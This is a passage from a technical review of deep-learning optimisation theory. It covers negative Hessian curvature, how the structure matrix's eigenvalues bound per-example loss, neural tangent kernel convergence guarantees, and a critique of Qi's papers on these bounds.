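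These problems weaken the claim by Sankar and Balasubramanian (2017), in *Are Saddles Good Enough for Deep Learning?*, that deep networks converge to saddle points. They trained small networks with 25 hidden units on MNIST and on features that a larger network had extracted from CIFAR-10, then counted the negative eigenvalues:

| Optimiser | MNIST, 19,885 weights | CIFAR-10 features, 6,685 weights |
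|---|---|---|
| Momentum | 2,383 (12%) | 410 (6%) |
| Adam | 2,274 (11%) | 1,515 (23%) |
| Adagrad | 3,123 (16%) | 272 (4%) |

Training stopped when the error changed by less than about 0.001 between epochs. This rule does not check the gradient, so the error may still have been decreasing. Counting negative eigenvalues also gives −0.000001 the same weight as −1. The results are good evidence that negative eigenvalues are common when training stops, but not that training has settled at a saddle.

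One way to search directly for critical points is to minimise the squared gradient norm, ½‖∇L‖². This can fail because the gradient of that quantity, H∇L, is zero at critical points and also wherever ∇L lies in a flat direction of the Hessian H. Frye, Simon and colleagues (2020), in *Critical Point-Finding Methods Reveal Gradient-Flat Regions of Deep Network Losses*, found that critical-point searches often end in such regions or pass through them. They advise caution about earlier results based on supposed critical points.

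With plain cross-entropy, a network that classifies every training image correctly cannot be at a saddle, because scaling up its last layer would still lower the loss. *Statistical Mechanics and Artificial Neural Networks* describes its ResNet-56 as at a saddle, but the network has 100% training accuracy, so this can only be approximately true. It has negative curvature, and its gradient is small rather than zero.

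### Few measurements in large image classifiers

Measurements of λmin in large image classifiers are scarce, and most cover isolated points in training rather than a whole run. This is partly because standard power iteration finds the eigenvalues of largest magnitude. *There is a Singularity in the Loss Landscape* (2022) reports that the top 20 found this way were always positive in its CIFAR-10 networks, so tracking them did not measure λmin.

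The most careful recent measurements come mainly from language models. Cai and colleagues found negative curvature throughout pre-training, with a magnitude below a tenth of λmax after warm-up. They call this regime the edge of convexity. Training on a quadratic approximation of the loss would eventually diverge in this regime at any learning rate, but real training remains stable. They report the same regime in ResNet-20 and ResNet-32, trained with SGD and squared error for 50 epochs, but both networks are small by current standards.

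On ImageNet, Ghorbani and colleagues found noticeable negative curvature in a ResNet-18 at the end of training. Gabdullin reports mainly positive spectra for a trained ResNet-18 and a small vision transformer, but a large negative part in the spectrum of a published vision transformer with 88% training accuracy. Another transformer, trained on CINIC-10 with an optimiser that uses estimates of the Hessian's diagonal, switched from a mainly positive spectrum at epoch 86 to a mainly negative one at epoch 87.

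Gabdullin attributes the negative spectra to optimisers that clip or average gradients. But the Hessian at given weights does not depend on the optimiser, so clipping or averaging could be the cause only if it led training to different weights. An error in the estimated spectrum could also explain the sudden switch.

Park and Kim (2022), in *How Do Vision Transformers Work?*, propose a measure that suits large networks better. They compute the top Hessian eigenvalues on each of many mini-batches and report the share that are negative. Their loss includes data augmentation and the penalty on large weights, because training minimises the loss with both included. Researchers can use the measure to compare architectures under matched conditions, but it does not estimate the full-data λmin, and batch noise can increase the negative share.

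## The structure matrix and how its eigenvalues bound the loss

A small gradient does not guarantee a small loss, because the gradient can also be small near a saddle or a poor minimum. The link between the two depends on the structure matrix, a small matrix that describes how a network's outputs respond to its weights. Unlike the Hessian's eigenvalues, the structure matrix's extreme eigenvalues bound an example's loss from below and above, given the size of that example's gradient.

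### The bound for squared error

Take one input and a network with C outputs, f₁ to f_C. The gradient ∇f_a collects the derivatives of output a with respect to every weight. The structure matrix A holds the inner products between these gradients:

A_ab = ∇f_a · ∇f_b

A ten-class classifier has a 10 × 10 structure matrix A for each input, however many weights it has. The diagonal entries measure how strongly each output responds to the weights, and the off-diagonal entries measure how much a weight change that raises one output also moves another. For any vector v, vᵀAv is the squared length of v₁∇f₁ + … + v_C∇f_C, so A has no negative eigenvalues. Its smallest eigenvalue, λmin(A), is zero only if some combination of the outputs has no first-order response to any change in the weights.

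Let e be the output error, f − y, so that the squared-error loss on this example is ℓ = ½‖e‖². The chain rule gives ∇ℓ = e₁∇f₁ + … + e_C∇f_C, and therefore

‖∇ℓ‖² = eᵀAe

Because A is symmetric, eᵀAe lies between λmin(A)‖e‖² and λmax(A)‖e‖². Replacing ‖e‖² with 2ℓ and rearranging gives

‖∇ℓ‖²/(2λmax(A)) ≤ ℓ ≤ ‖∇ℓ‖²/(2λmin(A))

Qi, Gong and Li (2025) proved the eigenvalue inequality in *Towards Understanding the Optimization Mechanisms in Deep Learning*. Qi (February 2026) then used it to bound the training loss in *Conjugate Learning Theory*.

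For example, suppose a network has two weights and outputs f₁ = 2w₁ and f₂ = w₂. Then A is diagonal, with entries 4 and 1. If the error is (0.6, 0.8), the loss is 0.5 and the squared gradient is 4 × 0.36 + 1 × 0.64 = 2.08. The bounds on the loss are 2.08/8 = 0.26 and 2.08/2 = 1.04.

Halving the sensitivity of both outputs, so that f₁ = w₁ and f₂ = ½w₂, and doubling the weights leaves the outputs unchanged and the loss at 0.5. Every entry of A shrinks fourfold, and the squared gradient falls from 2.08 to 0.52. The bounds stay at 0.26 and 1.04 because the squared gradient and the eigenvalues shrink by the same factor. Combining the new gradient with the old λmin(A) of 1 would give an incorrect upper bound of 0.26, which is below the actual loss. A falling gradient is therefore evidence of a falling loss only if λmin(A) has not fallen too.

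### A lower limit on λmin(A) from the last layer

In most image classifiers, λmin(A) cannot get close to zero. These networks end in a linear layer, f_a = u_a·h + b_a, where h is the vector of features from the last hidden layer. The weights u_a and the bias b_a affect only output a, so they add ‖h‖² + 1 to each diagonal entry of A and nothing elsewhere. The earlier layers add a matrix with no negative eigenvalues. Hence

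λmin(A) ≥ 1 + ‖h‖²

With squared error, the loss on each example is at most half the squared norm of its gradient, whatever the network's depth. This is because the derivative of the loss with respect to an output bias is the error in that output, so the full gradient is at least as long as the error vector. The bound does not explain how training makes every example's gradient small, which is the harder problem.

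### Cross-entropy and its constants

Under cross-entropy, the network outputs logits, which the softmax function converts into probabilities p. The derivative of the loss with respect to the logits is p − y, where y is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The squared gradient norm therefore lies between λmin(A)‖p − y‖² and λmax(A)‖p − y‖².

Turning this into a bound on the loss requires another step, because the loss is −log p_t, where p_t is the probability of the correct class. This loss is at most 1/p_t − 1, which equals the sum over classes of (p_a − y_a)²/p_a. Replacing every denominator with the smallest predicted probability, p_min, can only increase the sum. This gives the upper bound in Qi's February paper, which also has a lower bound:

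‖∇ℓ‖²/(2 ln 2 · λmax(A)) ≤ ℓ ≤ ‖∇ℓ‖²/(p_min · λmin(A))

The gap between the bounds grows as the classifier becomes confident, because p_min shrinks. In the simplest case, the logits themselves are the only weights, so A is the identity matrix. The first class is the correct one in each row:

| Predicted probabilities | Squared gradient | Lower bound | Loss | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.36 | 0.693 | 1.0 |
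| 0.99, 0.01 | 0.0002 | 0.00014 | 0.010 | 0.020 |
| 0.99, 0.0099, 0.0001 | 0.0002 | 0.00014 | 0.010 | 1.98 |

With two classes, the upper bound never exceeds twice the loss when the prediction is right, and the gap widens because the lower bound loosens. With three classes, the upper bound can also become very loose. In the last row it is almost 200 times the loss, because one wrong class is much less likely than the other.

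*Generalized Convexity and Smoothness via Conjugate Duality* (Qi, 2026), a follow-up from August, gives different constants. Its upper bound has 4p_min in the denominator instead of p_min. For the first row of the table, this gives 0.5/(4 × 0.5 × 1) = 0.25, but the loss is 0.693, so the formula is not a valid upper bound.

The error is in a step that uses convex conjugates, which convert a bound on one function into a bound on a related one. The conjugate of a‖x‖² is ‖v‖²/(4a). The August proof omits the 4 the first time it takes a conjugate but includes it the second time. Restoring the 4 gives exactly the February bounds, including the lower one, so the constants for cross-entropy should come from the February paper.

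### Gradient energy and the full-batch gradient

Averaging the bound for single examples over the training set gives a bound on the training loss. The average of ‖∇ℓᵢ‖² over the examples is the gradient energy. With squared error,

(gradient energy)/(2λmax) ≤ L ≤ (gradient energy)/(2λmin)

where λmax and λmin are the most extreme eigenvalues of A for any training input. A single unusual input can make this bound very loose. Suppose that 100 examples each have a squared gradient of 0.02, and that λmin(A) is 1 for 99 of them and 0.01 for the other. The upper bound on the training loss is then 1. Bounding each example with its own λmin(A) before averaging, as Qi's August paper does, gives 0.02.

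Gradient energy is not the squared norm of the full-batch gradient. The full-batch gradient averages the individual gradients first, so they can cancel, while gradient energy squares each one before averaging. Suppose that a dataset contains the same input twice, once with label 0 and once with label 1, and that the network's single output is its only weight:

| Output | Gradients of the two examples | Full-batch gradient | Gradient energy | Loss |
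|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 and −1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 and −0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| 1 | 1 and 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

Here A is always 1, so the loss is exactly half the gradient energy. At an output of 0.5, the full-batch gradient is zero and the loss is at its minimum, but the gradient energy is still 0.25 and could reach zero only if the network fit both labels at once.

The two papers by Qi describe this obstacle differently. The August paper defines a "model capacity risk", which is the lowest loss achievable on a batch minus the average lowest loss achievable on single examples. For the full dataset in the table, it is 0.125 − 0 = 0.125. The February paper proves that cross-entropy loss on a training set cannot fall below the uncertainty that remains in the labels once the inputs are known. For two identical inputs with opposite labels, that minimum is log 2, or about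 0.693.

Even when a network could fit every example, it does not follow that SGD makes the gradient energy small. Qi's February paper has a theorem about SGD with one example per batch. It guarantees only that the gradient energy gets down to about

4S(N − 1)D

where N is the number of training examples, S is the largest Hessian eigenvalue of any single example's loss at any weights, and D is the largest change that one step makes to the average loss on the other examples. With 50,000 examples and S = 10, this is about two million times D. To guarantee a gradient energy below 0.01, D would have to be below 0.000000005. D also counts steps that improve the loss on the other examples, so useful generalisation within the training set weakens the guarantee.

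The August version replaces this quantity with a term for gradient noise and acknowledges that the gradient energy need not converge to zero. It also bounds the mini-batch gradient. In batches of more than one example, individual gradients can cancel, as they do in the table.

### Whether training and architecture keep A under control

Qi argues in the February paper that small-batch SGD tends to shrink A. Each example's gradient is the output error multiplied by the output gradients, so as this product goes to zero, the output gradients should shrink too. But the product also goes to zero if only the error shrinks. Cohen and colleagues found that the output gradients kept growing late in training while the loss fell. The August paper suggests only that A may shrink as the gradient energy falls.

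Both papers also give theoretical reasons why some architectures should have better-conditioned structure matrices, one of which is network size. If the output gradients of a large network were independent random vectors drawn uniformly from a ball in weight space, they would be nearly perpendicular and nearly equal in length, so A would be close to a multiple of the identity. For ten outputs, the August formula bounds λmax(A)/λmin(A) at about 2.2 with 10,000 weights and 1.08 with a million.

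In real networks the outputs share hidden layers, so their gradients are not independent. The guarantee also holds only with probability 1 minus a term of order 1/C, which is not small for ten classes. If the ratio were near 1, the upper and lower bounds would nearly coincide for squared error, but the factor 1/p_min would still separate them under cross-entropy.

Skip connections, which add a block's input to its output, are the other architectural feature. In a plain deep network, the derivative of the output with respect to an early weight is a product of one factor per later layer. If each factor is below one, the product shrinks exponentially with depth. A skip connection adds the identity to each factor, which prevents this decay. The February paper concludes that the eigenvalues of A approach zero in deep plain networks, but this overlooks the last layer, whose derivatives contain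 none of these factors.

The August paper proves upper bounds on λmax(A) for networks with and without skip connections. With ten blocks, each of which stretches its input by a factor of at most 0.5, and weight derivatives of size at most 1, the bound is 1.33 without skip connections and about 2,660 with them. These bounds don't show whether skip connections raise λmin(A), the eigenvalue that the upper bound on the loss depends on.

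### How A relates to the Hessian

Let J be the matrix whose rows are the output gradients for one input, so that A = JJᵀ. Let G be the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the outputs. The Gauss–Newton term for this input is JᵀGJ. Under squared error, G is the identity, so this term is JᵀJ. Since JᵀJ and JJᵀ have the same nonzero eigenvalues, the largest eigenvalue of the Gauss–Newton term equals λmax(A).

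For other losses, Qi's February paper proves that

λmin(G) · λmax(A) ≤ λmax(H) ≤ λmax(G) · λmax(A)

where H is the Hessian of the loss on one input, averaged over its possible labels. The proof assumes that the network's prediction already equals the average label, which makes the residual term vanish. An output of 0.5 satisfies this for the input with conflicting labels 0 and 1. For an image with only one possible label, cross-entropy training satisfies it only in the limit of infinite confidence, where G is zero and so are both bounds.

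The lower bound is uninformative for softmax classifiers even when the assumption holds. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so G has a zero eigenvalue and λmin(G) · λmax(A) = 0. The proof treats G as positive definite, but for softmax it is not. For example, if 2w₁ and w₂ are the logits of two classes with probability ½ each, λmax(G) is ½ and λmax(A) is 4. The bounds are then 0 and 2, and the Hessian's largest eigenvalue is 1.25.

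The upper bound is more useful than the lower bound. Because G shrinks late in cross-entropy training, the Hessian's largest eigenvalue can fall even while λmax(A) rises, so one can plateau while the other is still changing. The smallest eigenvalue of A, λmin(A), is unrelated to the Hessian's most negative eigenvalue because A contains none of the second derivatives that make up the residual term.

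The theorem also applies to one input at a time, whereas the sharpness describes the average loss over the whole training set. Suppose the loss is squared error and N inputs have structure matrices with the same λmax(A). If all the inputs have identical output gradients, the largest eigenvalue of the full Gauss–Newton term is λmax(A). If gradients from different inputs are perpendicular, it is λmax(A)/N. With 50,000 images, this eigenvalue can therefore differ by a factor of 50,000 for the same structure matrices.

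### The kernel matrix

The neural tangent kernel matrix, or kernel matrix K, also compares gradients at different inputs. For a network with one output, its entry ∇f(xᵢ)·∇f(xⱼ) measures how much a training step on example j changes the output for example i. With N examples and C outputs, K has NC rows, and the structure matrices of the individual inputs are the C × C blocks along its diagonal.

As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes, if all the eigenvalues of K are positive, changing the weights can correct any pattern of training errors. K can have a zero eigenvalue even when every structure matrix has only positive eigenvalues. In the example with conflicting labels, A is 1 for each copy of the input, but all four entries of K are 1, so K's eigenvalues are 2 and 0. The eigenvector for 0 corresponds to raising one copy's output and lowering the other's, which no network can do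 when the inputs are identical.

K also supplies the bound for the full-batch gradient that A cannot. If e now holds the errors on all N examples, then for squared error

‖∇L‖² = eᵀKe/N² ≥ (2λmin(K)/N) · L

When λmin(K) is positive, a zero full-batch gradient therefore implies zero training loss. With the conflicting labels, λmin(K) is zero, so the full-batch gradient can be zero while the loss is 0.125.

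### A guaranteed rate for very wide networks

The eigenvalues of K also determine how fast training proceeds. Take the sum, instead of the average, of the squared-error losses over the examples, and let the learning rate be infinitesimally small. The weights then move along −Σⱼ eⱼ∇f(xⱼ). The output for example i changes at the rate given by the inner product of that motion with ∇f(xᵢ), so

de/dt = −Ke

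If K stays constant, the error along each of its eigenvectors shrinks exponentially, at a rate equal to the eigenvalue. For two similar inputs, K might have 1 on its diagonal and 0.9 elsewhere, which gives eigenvalues of 1.9 and 0.1. The part of the error that the two inputs share then shrinks a hundredfold in 2.4 units of time, while the difference between their errors takes 46 units to shrink as much. The smallest eigenvalue, λmin(K), is the slowest possible rate, but training is much faster if the errors lie mostly along other eigenvectors.

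Du, Poczós and colleagues (2018), in *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks*, turned this into a convergence proof for a ReLU network with one hidden layer of m units. They fixed the output weights at random signs, scaled the output by 1/√m and trained only the first layer. Let λ₀ be the smallest eigenvalue of K at initialisation in the limit of infinite width. They prove that λ₀ is positive if no two inputs are parallel, and that in a wide enough network

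‖e(t)‖² ≤ exp(−λ₀t) · ‖e(0)‖²

with high probability. Their formula for the limiting kernel shows how strongly the guarantee depends on the data. For two inputs of length one:

| Angle between the inputs | λ₀ | Guaranteed time for a hundredfold fall in squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 90° | 0.5 | 9 |
| 10° | 0.035 | 132 |
| 1° | 0.003 | about 1,600 |

The main difficulty in the proof is that K changes as the weights move. Du and colleagues handle it in three steps:

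1. At initialisation, a wide network's K is close to the infinite-width limit, so λmin(K) is at least ¾λ₀.
2. K depends only on the inputs and on which hidden units are active for each of them. If every hidden unit's weight vector stays close to its starting point, few units switch on or off, and λmin(K) stays above ½λ₀.
3. While λmin(K) is above ½λ₀, the error shrinks exponentially, so the total distance that each weight vector can travel is limited. That distance is at most of order 1/√m, because of the scaling of the output.

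In a wide enough network, the limit in step 3 is smaller than the distance that step 2 allows, so the weights can never move far enough to break the condition that keeps them close. By the same argument, K changes by only about 1/√m over all of training.

The required width grows as N⁶/(λ₀⁴δ³), where δ is the allowed probability of failure. For 1,000 examples, N⁶ alone is 10¹⁸, and dividing by λ₀⁴ and δ³ makes the width larger still. Du and colleagues used simple probability bounds and expected sharper ones to reduce the width. *Gradient Descent Finds Global Minima of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) extends the approach to deep networks. There, the guaranteed rate again depends on the smallest eigenvalue of a matrix of this kind, and the required width is still polynomial in the number of examples.

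The eigenvalues of K barely change from the first step, as in the wide-network theory of Lewkowycz and colleagues. Their stability is a reason to expect convergence at a certain rate, but it does not show how much training is complete.

### How far K moves at ordinary widths

In practical image classifiers, K changes substantially. *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2018), which introduced the kernel, includes a small test of the effect of width, using depth-four networks trained with squared error on a simple two-dimensional function. After 200 steps, the kernel had grown noticeably at width 500 but was almost unchanged at width 10,000.

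Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, followed the kernel through the training of a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They measured the distance between the kernel matrices K and K′ at two times as

1 − tr(KK′)/(‖K‖ ‖K′‖)

where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries and ‖K‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The kernel changed quickly during the first two or three epochs. After that it changed more slowly, at a roughly constant speed. They saw similar behaviour in a wide residual network and a simple convolutional network.

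They also tested whether these changes affected performance. They trained a network normally up to a chosen epoch, then replaced it with its linear approximation at that point, which freezes the kernel, and continued training. Within three or four epochs, the kernel outperformed the one from initialisation by a factor of three. Freezing it after 15% to 45% of normal training gave about the same performance as training the full network throughout. Most of the useful change in the kernel therefore happens early, although the kernel keeps changing afterwards.

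This distance ignores overall scale. If every entry of K doubled, all its eigenvalues would double but the distance would be zero. Fort and colleagues' measurements therefore show that the kernel's structure changes, but they cannot show whether λmin(K) or λmax(K) rises, falls or levels off.

Under cross-entropy, width alone may not keep the kernel fixed. *Divergence of Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel in Classification Problems* (2025) describes a fully connected network of width 2,000 that learned to classify six points on a circle. At initialisation, the kernel approached its infinite-width limit as the width increased, as the theory predicts. But during 10,000 epochs of training, the outputs kept growing and the kernel diverged. Du and colleagues' convergence proof covers only squared error. They note that an earlier proof for cross-entropy, by Li and Liang, needs a wider network for each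 lower target loss, so it does not guarantee that a network of fixed width will reach zero loss.

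## Experiments on the structure matrix in image classifiers

Three papers, one by Qi and colleagues (March 2025) and two by Qi alone (February and August 2026), test whether the structure matrix A and the gradient together track the loss in real networks. In all three, the loss and its bounds move together once training is under way. In the February paper, the gradient energy also tracks the loss closely after the extreme eigenvalues of A settle. However, much of this agreement follows from algebra and would appear in almost any run where the loss falls a long way.

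The basic comparison is similar in each paper. Let e be the error on one example, which under cross-entropy is the vector of predicted probabilities minus the label. Because ‖∇ℓ‖² = eᵀAe,

log‖∇ℓ‖² − log λmax(A) ≤ log‖e‖² ≤ log‖∇ℓ‖² − log λmin(A)

This holds for any network at any weights with λmin(A) above zero, so seeing the error fall between the two bounds tests the code, not the theory. The papers therefore also measure how closely the curves move together, using the Pearson correlation within a short window that slides along the run. The correlation is 1 when two quantities lie exactly on an upward-sloping line.

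### One epoch on MNIST

Qi and colleagues trained four small networks, two of them with skip connections, on MNIST for one epoch, or about 940 batches. They used cross-entropy loss and SGD with momentum, with a learning rate of 0.01 and a batch size of 64. Each window covered 50 points. The two bounds moved closer together during training. In all four networks, the correlation between the error and each bound approached 1 after the paper's "500th epoch", which must mean the 500th batch, since there was only one epoch.

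They then varied the depth of one plain network and its counterpart with skip connections, using up to five blocks. In the plain network, the eigenvalues of A settled later when there were more blocks, and the error began to fall at about the time they settled. Skip connections made the eigenvalues settle sooner and sped up training.

In these runs, the eigenvalues therefore became steady when progress began, not when it ended. The settling did not necessarily cause the progress, since the gradients in the early layers of a deep plain network can be tiny at first, which could delay both.

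### Standard classifiers and 16-image training sets

In the February paper, Qi trained LeNet, ResNet-18 and a vision transformer on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, using both cross-entropy and squared error. The full-dataset runs lasted 20 epochs with batches of 32. Qi also drew 16 images from each dataset and trained on each set alone for 60 epochs with batches of two, which gives 480 steps. All the networks used layer normalisation instead of batch normalisation so that they would behave the same in training and testing.

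In all 24 combinations of network, loss and training set, the correlation between the error and its bounds approached 1 soon after training began. The gradient energy correlated less strongly with the error, though on the 16-image sets this correlation also approached 1 once the extreme eigenvalues had settled. Qi concludes that the gradient energy fully controls the loss only when the eigenvalues are stable.

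The weaker correlation for gradient energy shows that A changed enough during training to affect the relationship between gradient and loss. The settling of the eigenvalues is harder to interpret because Qi used a cosine schedule, and the falling learning rate would tend to make them settle late in the run even if training were far from finished.

Training on 16 images is much easier than training on the full dataset, although Qi argues that they are the same non-convex problem because the network is the same. The loss also depends on the data. With 16 CIFAR-10 images, the network has 160 output errors to remove, compared with 500,000 for the full training set, and there are fewer examples whose gradients can conflict.

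### Why steady eigenvalues raise the correlation

Adding a constant to a variable does not change its Pearson correlation with another variable. If log λmin(A) is constant over a window, the upper bound is the log of the gradient energy plus a constant, so both have the same correlation with the loss. The same applies to the lower bound when log λmax(A) is constant. The gradient energy therefore comes to track the loss as well as the bounds do for a mathematical reason, and the only empirical finding is that their shared correlation is close to 1.

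Even this closeness depends heavily on how fast the error is falling. The squared gradient equals ρ‖e‖², where ρ is an average of the eigenvalues of A, weighted by the direction of e. Suppose the eigenvalues are fixed at about 0.7 and 1.4, and the direction of the error changes so that log₂ρ is 0, 0.5, −0.5 and 0 at four successive points. The correlation between the log of the squared gradient and the log of the squared error is then:

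| Log₂ of the squared error at the four points | Correlation |
|---|---|
| 0, −1, −2, −3 | 0.96 |
| 0, −0.1, −0.2, −0.3 | 0.55 |

The matrix and the changes in ρ are identical in both rows. The first correlation is higher only because the error halves at every point. Such a steep fall is more likely with small training sets, since a network can greatly reduce its error on 16 images. On a full dataset the error may fall more slowly, so other fluctuations could lower the correlation more.

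The February paper's windows contain only four points. For two unrelated, normally distributed quantities, the correlation over four independent points is equally likely to take any value between −1 and 1, so it exceeds 0.9 in 5% of windows by chance. If the points were independent, a correlation that high would practically never occur by chance in the 50-point windows of the other two papers.

Successive points in a training run are not independent, however, and a longer window does not remove a shared trend. If the logs of two quantities both fall linearly during training, the correlation between those logs is exactly 1, whether or not one quantity controls the other. A more demanding test would be to remove the trend first, then check whether unusual changes in the gradient energy coincide with unusual changes in the loss.

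### More losses and datasets, and a test with false labels

Qi's August paper repeats the comparison in more settings, using 50-point windows. It adds two text datasets, TREC (questions sorted by type) and SST-2 (film reviews sorted by sentiment). Qi also trains ResNet-18 with two more standard losses, and a small network with losses that raise the error to powers from 2 to 6. The small-network runs used only ten MNIST images. Qi again reports correlations approaching 1 and gradient energy that falls during training.

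The experimental design also lists ResNets with 34, 50, 101 and 152 layers, trained on CIFAR-10 for 80 epochs with Adam. The paper presents training curves only for the 18-layer ResNet, so it provides no evidence that the pattern extends to the deeper networks.

Qi used a false-label check to try to show that the bounds are not trivially informative. Qi trained networks on the correct labels, then evaluated the loss and its bounds using randomly chosen wrong labels. The gradient energy became very large, and the bounds no longer usefully constrained the loss. Qi concludes that the bounds become informative only when SGD has reduced the gradient energy enough.

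The paper attributes part of this result to a "severely mismatched" spectrum. That cannot be right, because A depends on the network and the input but not on the label. The paper notes elsewhere that changing the labels does not change the output gradients.

A simpler explanation is that cross-entropy loss can keep growing when the squared error cannot. Suppose a two-class network gives the correct class a probability of 99%. Measured against the wrong label, its loss is 4.6 and its squared error is 1.96. At 99.99%, the loss doubles to 9.2, but the squared error rises by only 2% because it cannot exceed 2. Unless A changes, the gradient therefore hardly grows with the loss.

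The upper bound also becomes much looser, because it divides by the smallest predicted probability. If A is the identity matrix, the February paper's formula gives an upper bound about 43 times the false-label loss in the first case and about 2,200 times in the second. With squared error, the upper bound is at most λmax(A)/λmin(A) times the loss, whichever label is used. The check therefore shows more about cross-entropy on confident wrong answers than about how SGD trains networks.

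Qi acknowledges that the experiments compare the shapes of curves instead of the absolute values of the bounds, and that "the reported evidence is therefore correlational". Qi also picked the training settings to ensure convergence, so there are no failed runs to show whether the eigenvalues behave differently when training goes wrong. None of the three papers reports repeated training runs with different random seeds, and none sets a rule for calling the eigenvalues stable and then uses it to forecast the loss in new runs.

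### Width and depth at random initialisation

The two 2026 papers also measure how architecture affects A before training, using small custom networks on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images. They raise the width setting from 16 to 1,600 with a single block and, separately, the depth from 1 to 100 blocks at a width setting of 64. The February paper tests one plain network and its counterpart with skip connections, and the August paper tests two such pairs.

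As width increased, both extreme eigenvalues rose unevenly, then levelled off and moved closer together. Deepening the networks by adding blocks made both eigenvalues fall rapidly in those without skip connections and grow exponentially in those with them.

The fall in plain networks depends on the initialisation as well as on depth. Qi used PyTorch, which by default draws each weight from a uniform distribution with variance 1/(3n), where n is the number of inputs to the neuron. In a wide ReLU network with layers of equal width, this shrinks the squared length of the backward signal about sixfold per layer, or about 60 million-fold over ten layers. He initialisation uses a variance of 2/n, which keeps the signal about the same size on average, so a deep plain network need not show such a steep fall.

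The exponential growth with skip connections could force a much smaller learning rate, because under squared error the largest Gauss–Newton eigenvalue for one input equals λmax(A). If each block lengthens the backward signal by 10%, its squared length grows about 190 million-fold over 100 blocks.

The February paper argues that larger eigenvalues also tighten the bounds on the loss. But for a given error, scaling A up scales the squared gradient by the same factor, so the gap between the bounds depends only on the ratio λmax(A)/λmin(A).

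### The independence assumption

Qi explains the narrowing ratio by assuming that the gradients of different outputs behave like independent random vectors, which are nearly perpendicular when there are many weights. For ten outputs, 10,000 weights and vectors of length at most 1, the inner product of any two vectors is unlikely to exceed about 0.037 in magnitude. These inner products are the off-diagonal entries of A, while the diagonal entries are close to 1.

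By Gershgorin's theorem, each eigenvalue differs from some diagonal entry by at most the sum of the magnitudes of the other entries in that row. Here that sum is at most about 0.33, so all ten eigenvalues lie between roughly 0.67 and 1.33. More weights make the off-diagonal entries smaller and bring the eigenvalues closer together.

Qi and colleagues say that this assumption generally holds in large networks just after random initialisation, may fail early in training and becomes approximately true again later. They infer this partly from the eigenvalue ratio, which the assumption is supposed to predict. They also call the assumption relatively stringent and say the accuracy of conclusions based on it needs further examination.

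If the gradients of different outputs were independent, each input's structure matrix would be nearly diagonal. A separate study, *A Fast, Well-Founded Approximation to the Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel* (2022), gives reason to doubt that they are. It finds that the kernel linking different outputs is "very far from being diagonal" in most practical networks, even though theory predicts a diagonal one at infinite width.

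The last layer alone could explain much of the narrowing, because it adds 1 + ‖h‖² to every diagonal entry of A, where h is the vector of final features. For example, a network with one hidden layer might have features with an average square of 0.1, and its first layer's weights might contribute a matrix with eigenvalues between 0 and 5. Under PyTorch's default initialisation, widening the hidden layer leaves the size of this contribution about the same.

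| Hidden units | Added by the last layer | Range of eigenvalues of A | Largest possible ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2.6 | 2.6 to 7.6 | 2.9 |
| 1,600 | 161 | 161 to 166 | 1.03 |

The ratio approaches 1 here even if the first layer's contributions to different outputs are strongly correlated. The example also reproduces the rise of both eigenvalues with width.

In deep plain networks, the last layer could narrow the ratio for a less desirable reason. When the backward signal vanishes, the earlier layers contribute almost nothing to A, which leaves 1 + ‖h‖² on the diagonal and values near zero elsewhere. If the features are also small, both eigenvalues approach 1. Qi and colleagues found that both approached 1 as they added layers without skip connections, and took this as support for the independence assumption. But the same thing would happen if the early layers had almost stopped affecting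 the output.

Their training runs show that a ratio near 1 does not make a network easy to train. Adding blocks to the plain network brought the ratio closer to 1 but made the error fall later. With skip connections, the ratio moved further from 1 as depth increased, yet training was faster. The number of weights cannot explain the difference, because an identity skip connection adds none. The 2026 papers report that the ratio moves closer to 1 as either width or depth increases, which conflicts with the 2025 result for networks with skip connections.

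### Independent work on Gauss–Newton conditioning

*Theoretical characterisation of the Gauss-Newton conditioning in Neural Networks* studies a related ratio, the largest eigenvalue of the Gauss–Newton matrix divided by its smallest nonzero one. This matrix combines all the training examples, whereas each structure matrix describes one input. Its measurements at initialisation agree only partly with Qi's:

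| Change to the network | Ratio for A (Qi) | Ratio for the Gauss–Newton matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Greater width | Falls | Falls in linear networks, rises in a Leaky ReLU network with one hidden layer |
| Greater depth at fixed width, no skip connections | Falls | Rises roughly with the square of depth in linear networks |
| Greater depth, with skip connections | Rises in the 2025 paper, falls in the 2026 papers | Lower than without skip connections in linear networks |

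The paper derives an upper bound on the Gauss–Newton ratio for linear networks from the singular values of their weight matrices, which measure how much each matrix stretches different directions. Width helps because it evens out the stretching. A random matrix with 100 rows and 400 columns stretches some directions about three times as much as others, but with 1,600 columns the factor is only about 1.7. A deeper network multiplies more matrices together, which can compound the differences. Increasing the width in proportion to the depth slowed the growth of the ratio, and a large enough width reversed it.

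Skip connections add a constant to each singular value if the singular vectors of neighbouring layers line up. Singular values of 2 and 0.1 have a ratio of 20, but adding 1 to both reduces the ratio to about 2.7. Measurements on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with three random initialisations each, confirmed that skip connections lowered the Gauss–Newton ratio.

The results for depth are compatible because the two ratios can move in opposite directions. For a single image, the gradients of the ten outputs may be nearly perpendicular, which makes A well conditioned. But if two images have almost the same output gradients, the Gauss–Newton matrix still has a very small eigenvalue for changes that would separate their outputs. Training may therefore be slow to fit all the images even when A is well conditioned for each one.

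The same paper also links conditioning to training speed in an experiment that removes various proportions of a ResNet-20's smallest initial weights before training it on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. The sparser networks trained more slowly and had a higher Gauss–Newton ratio. Removing weights also changes what a network can represent, so poor conditioning may not be the only cause of the slowdown.

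## Whether a plateau in the eigenvalues predicts convergence

People who link steady eigenvalues with convergence may mean any of three things:

- Once the weights converge, the eigenvalues stop changing. This is true under mild conditions.
- Once the eigenvalues stop changing, training has converged. This is false, and the counterexamples include ordinary training runs.
- The eigenvalues help to forecast how long training will take or where the loss will end up. There is some evidence for this, but it comes from the whole spectrum in restricted settings, not from a plateau in λmax or λmin.

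### Converged weights give steady eigenvalues

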